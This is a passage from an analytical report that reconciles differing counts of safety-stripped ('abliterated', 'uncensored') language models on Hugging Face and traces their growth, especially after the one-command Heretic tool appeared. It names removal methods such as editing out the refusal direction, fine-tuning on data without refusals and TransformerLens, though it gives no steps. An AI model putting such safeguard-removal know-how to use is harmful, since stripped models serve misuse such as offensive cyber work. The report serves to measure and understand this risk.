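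The catalogue's 15,000 looks out of line with the other totals for "abliterated" because its definition is much broader, covering custom fine-tunes and every compressed copy. That makes it closer to a count of safety-stripped variants in general. 10a Labs counted 12,182 such variants in early March 2026, when uploads were running at roughly 1,000 a month. At that rate, the total would have passed 15,000 around the beginning of June.

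The catalogue also lists about twice as many accounts as 10a Labs, whose producers and converters total roughly 1,800 when accounts in both groups are counted once. It may include many people who published only one or two models. It also tracks models that disappear, and if its total includes deleted models, that total would be higher than what a search of the live site returns.

### Why did three labels find fewer models than two?

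Casper found about 7,000 models in November 2025 by searching for two labels, while Stokel-Walker found about 6,500 the following July by searching for three. The true discrepancy is larger than 500 because uploaders kept publishing models between the two counts. 10a Labs reports 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026, so January and February alone probably added close to 2,000 models. Even if Triangle104's 936 copies were gone by July, a name search for all three labels should have found around 8,000 models, not counting any published in December or after February.

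The most likely explanation is that the two men were describing different searches. The site's search bar matches names, but Stokel-Walker writes about models "tagged" with the labels. Many uploaders put a label in a model's name but not in its tags.

Lin and colleagues collected 1,825 uncensored models to train their classifier, drawing on a directory of 352 and the text models tagged "uncensored". The tag must therefore have supplied about 1,470, or slightly more if the two sources overlapped. A search of the hub for their 15 terms returned 15,732 text models. Some of the difference is due to the other fourteen terms, but a tag search clearly covers much less.

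Adding "heretic" to a tag search also makes little difference, because the Heretic program adds the other two tags by default. Adding it to a name search would bring in many more models, because names that end in "-heretic" often contain neither of the older labels.

Casper's search probably also returned image generators, since he doesn't mention restricting it to text models and people also call image models "uncensored". He may also have added the two result totals, counting models with both words in their names twice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, saying only that people have fine-tuned "thousands" of text models to disable their safeguards, which fits every total in the table.

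The July figure may instead cover only "abliterated" models, with the other two words added as near-synonyms. If there were over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May, a month or two of growth would bring the number to about 6,500. They would then account for almost all of the July figure, leaving very few models labelled only "uncensored", a word people had been using since 2023. Stokel-Walker doesn't say who counted the models or how, so it's hard to choose between these explanations. Under either one, the smaller number is not evidence of a decline.

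NCITE's "more than 5,000" in September does not strictly contradict NPR's "over 6,000" in May. NCITE may have repeated a number from earlier in the year. Deletions could also have lowered the total, but they would have had to outnumber several months of new uploads. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which whoever made that version had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", but one model is far too few to explain the lower figure.

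### Growth from 2023 to early 2025

A single study that dates its models is a better guide to growth than a comparison of totals from different searches. Lin and colleagues found 42 models created in April 2023 and 872 created in March 2025. The monthly count therefore rose 21-fold in 23 months, doubling about every five months if the growth was steady.

Copying accounts for part of this. About three quarters of their uncensored models are compressed copies. If the same was true in March 2025, about 220 of that month's 872 models were not copies. We don't know how many of the 42 from April 2023 were copies. If none were, the number of models that weren't copies rose about fivefold. If three quarters were, it rose 21-fold, like the total.

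The hub was also growing quickly, reaching about 2.8 times its earlier size in the 13 months to March 2025. If it had grown at that pace since April 2023, it would have become about six times as large over the whole period. If there were almost no copies at the start, copying and the hub's growth could together explain the entire 21-fold rise, without any increase in the share of uploaders who strip models.

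The effect of increased labelling on the counts is harder to test for these years. Most candidates came from keyword searches, so an existing stripped model would look new in the data if its uploader began calling it "uncensored". The word "abliterated" only came into use in May 2024, and makers of abliterated models adopted it as a kind of trademark, so the newer models may well have been easier to find than those from 2023.

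### The slowdown of 2025

Sokhansanj found that monthly releases rose fastest in the second half of 2024 and that the increase had slowed by August 2025. Lin and colleagues' counts fit this. Their data ran to 1 July 2025, but they described the rise only up to March, which suggests that the counts for the next three months were no higher.

The slowdown is probably real. Deletions make past growth look faster than it was, so they can't explain the slowdown. A change in vocabulary could explain it if makers had moved to words outside Sokhansanj's list, but "heretic" didn't appear on models until that November.

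Sokhansanj's explanation is less convincing. He thinks there were fewer notable new models to modify, probably because rising training costs had reduced the number of companies making them. But people evidently had new models to strip. Casper describes 2025 as a year in which a powerful new open-weight model appeared "every few weeks". Sokhansanj's own dataset has 429 variants of Qwen3, which Alibaba released only at the end of April 2025. 10a Labs found that 55 percent of new uncensored repositories in the second quarter of that year were based on Chinese models, up from 1 percent in early 2024.

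A simpler explanation is that the number of people able to strip a model had stopped growing. Most people with the skill and interest may already have been doing it before Heretic, a tool that strips a model with one command. What happened after Heretic appeared fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

### The jump after Heretic

10a Labs reports an average of about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 in the four and a half months after it. The table also gives other monthly rates calculated from the company's figures. The calculations assume that Heretic accounted for 54 percent of originals throughout the later period, and they use the peak upload rate to set limits on the number of copies.

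| Monthly average | Before Heretic | After Heretic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All originals | 89 | 338 | 3.8 times |
| Originals with signs of Heretic | 0 | about 183 | – |
| Other originals | 89 | about 155 | 1.7 times |
| Copies and merges | at least 245 | at most 740 | at most 3 times |
| Accounts publishing their first original | 29 | 92 | 3.2 times |

More copying doesn't explain the jump. The counts of 89 and 338 exclude repackaged copies, provided that GPT-5 sorted the repositories correctly. Copies also increased by a smaller factor than originals did. There were at least 2.7 copies and merges per original before Heretic and at most 2.2 afterwards.

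*A larger hub* doesn't explain the increase either. Between March and September 2025, the hub gained about 100,000 models a month. If stripped models had only kept pace with everything else, the hub would have had to gain nearly 400,000 a month from November on, which would have almost doubled its size by the following March. A general surge of uploads also wouldn't explain why one new tool's name appears on half of the new originals.

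*More labelling* could explain part of the jump, because Heretic labels its models automatically. It could explain all of the jump only if 10a Labs missed about three out of four originals before November 2025 and almost none since. That seems too extreme, especially as the company crawled the accounts of 15 prolific makers, but a smaller change is plausible. If the search found half of the originals before Heretic and three quarters afterwards, the true monthly numbers would be about 178 and 451, an increase of 2.5 times instead of 3.8.

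Two other things make the increase look larger than it was. Owners had more time to delete the earlier models. The earlier average also covers the whole of 2024, when there were fewer makers, so production just before Heretic was probably above 89 a month. About 106 of November's originals showed no sign of Heretic. If that was the normal monthly output at the time, the rise to 338 was roughly 3.2-fold.

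*More removal* is therefore the main explanation, and the evidence on makers supports it. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Makers who used Heretic published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 3.5 for those who used TransformerLens, a Python library for examining and editing a model's internals, and 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who fine-tuned, even though Heretic's users had only a few months to publish a second.

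Models with Heretic's name on them account for roughly three quarters of the increase. The number of originals without signs of Heretic also rose, from 89 a month to about 155. Some of these must be Heretic models whose makers removed the evidence, and others may come from rival tools or from people who had been fine-tuning all along.

NPR's comparison of about 600 abliterated models in 2024 with over 6,000 in May 2026 suggests much faster growth. This tenfold increase describes the spread of the label better than the spread of safety removal. The label "abliterated" didn't exist before May 2024, so the counts include models whose makers would once have written "uncensored", as well as models whose software added the word automatically. The number of originals in 10a Labs' data grew far less. At the average rate of 89 a month, there would have been about 1,070 by the end of 2024. There were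 3,471 by early March 2026, roughly three times as many, and continuing at 338 a month to the end of May would make it about four times as many.

NCITE states that no abliterated model existed in 2023. That is true of the technique and the word, but people were already publishing models safety-stripped by other methods that year, including WizardLM-7B-Uncensored.

### What share of the hub are they?

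Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were at most 0.43 percent of the hub, which then had over two million models. Lin and colleagues' 11,598 were about 0.7 percent of the 1.75 million or so models that the hub probably held by July 2025. They describe finding them among "over 700K" models, which would be 1.7 percent, but that hub total was a year out of date. If the hub kept gaining 100,000 models a month, 10a Labs' 12,182 were a little under 0.5 percent in March 2026.

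These percentages compare text models with all the models on the hub, which hosts every kind. If a quarter of the hub's models generate text, Sokhansanj's repositories would be about 1.7 percent of those. The true fraction that generate text is uncertain, so 0.4 percent is easier to defend, provided it isn't read as the share of language models.

In early 2026, safety-stripped variants made up a larger share of new uploads than of the whole hub, so their overall share was growing. They accounted for around 1,000 of perhaps 100,000 new repositories a month, or about 1 percent.

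### Do abliterated models outnumber the rest?

According to WXXI News, NCITE found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber models that had their guardrails removed in other ways. The story doesn't describe how NCITE identified the methods. In April, NCITE (2026) directed readers to a brief on censored, uncensored and abliterated models, so the centre may have sorted the models by those words.

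A comparison of "abliterated" and "uncensored" models is unreliable if it sorts them by name or tag, because "uncensored" is not a method. vkshdev describes *Qwen-3.8-27B-Uncensored* as abliterated, meaning its refusal direction was edited out of its weights, but its name contains only "uncensored", so sorting by name would put it in the wrong group. Sorting by tag would put most Heretic models in both groups.

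A count by label can also overstate how dominant abliteration is, because it would miss some fine-tuned models with brand names such as Dolphin.

How often a model refuses isn't a reliable way to tell whether it is uncensored or abliterated. NCITE also describes uncensored models as less likely to refuse and abliterated ones as having no guardrails at all, but Audnai claims that its abliterated GLM-5.3, which Stokel-Walker describes, still refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests. In Abliterlitics' tests of Gemma variants, one named only "uncensored" complied more often than one named "abliterated-uncensored".

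The claim may still be correct. 10a Labs' figures imply that about 820 originals, or 24 percent, showed signs of Heretic by early March 2026. Another 17 percent were abliterated with an unknown tool, which brings the abliterated share to 41 percent. Since 21 percent of originals showed no sign of any technique, abliteration accounts for just over half of those whose technique is known, even before adding the models edited with TransformerLens.

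If all the originals with no visible technique were fine-tuned, abliterated models could still have been a minority in March. Their share had probably grown by May, because Heretic alone accounted for more than half of the new originals. Someone could settle this by checking a random sample of the originals with no visible technique for the pattern that basic abliteration leaves in the weights.
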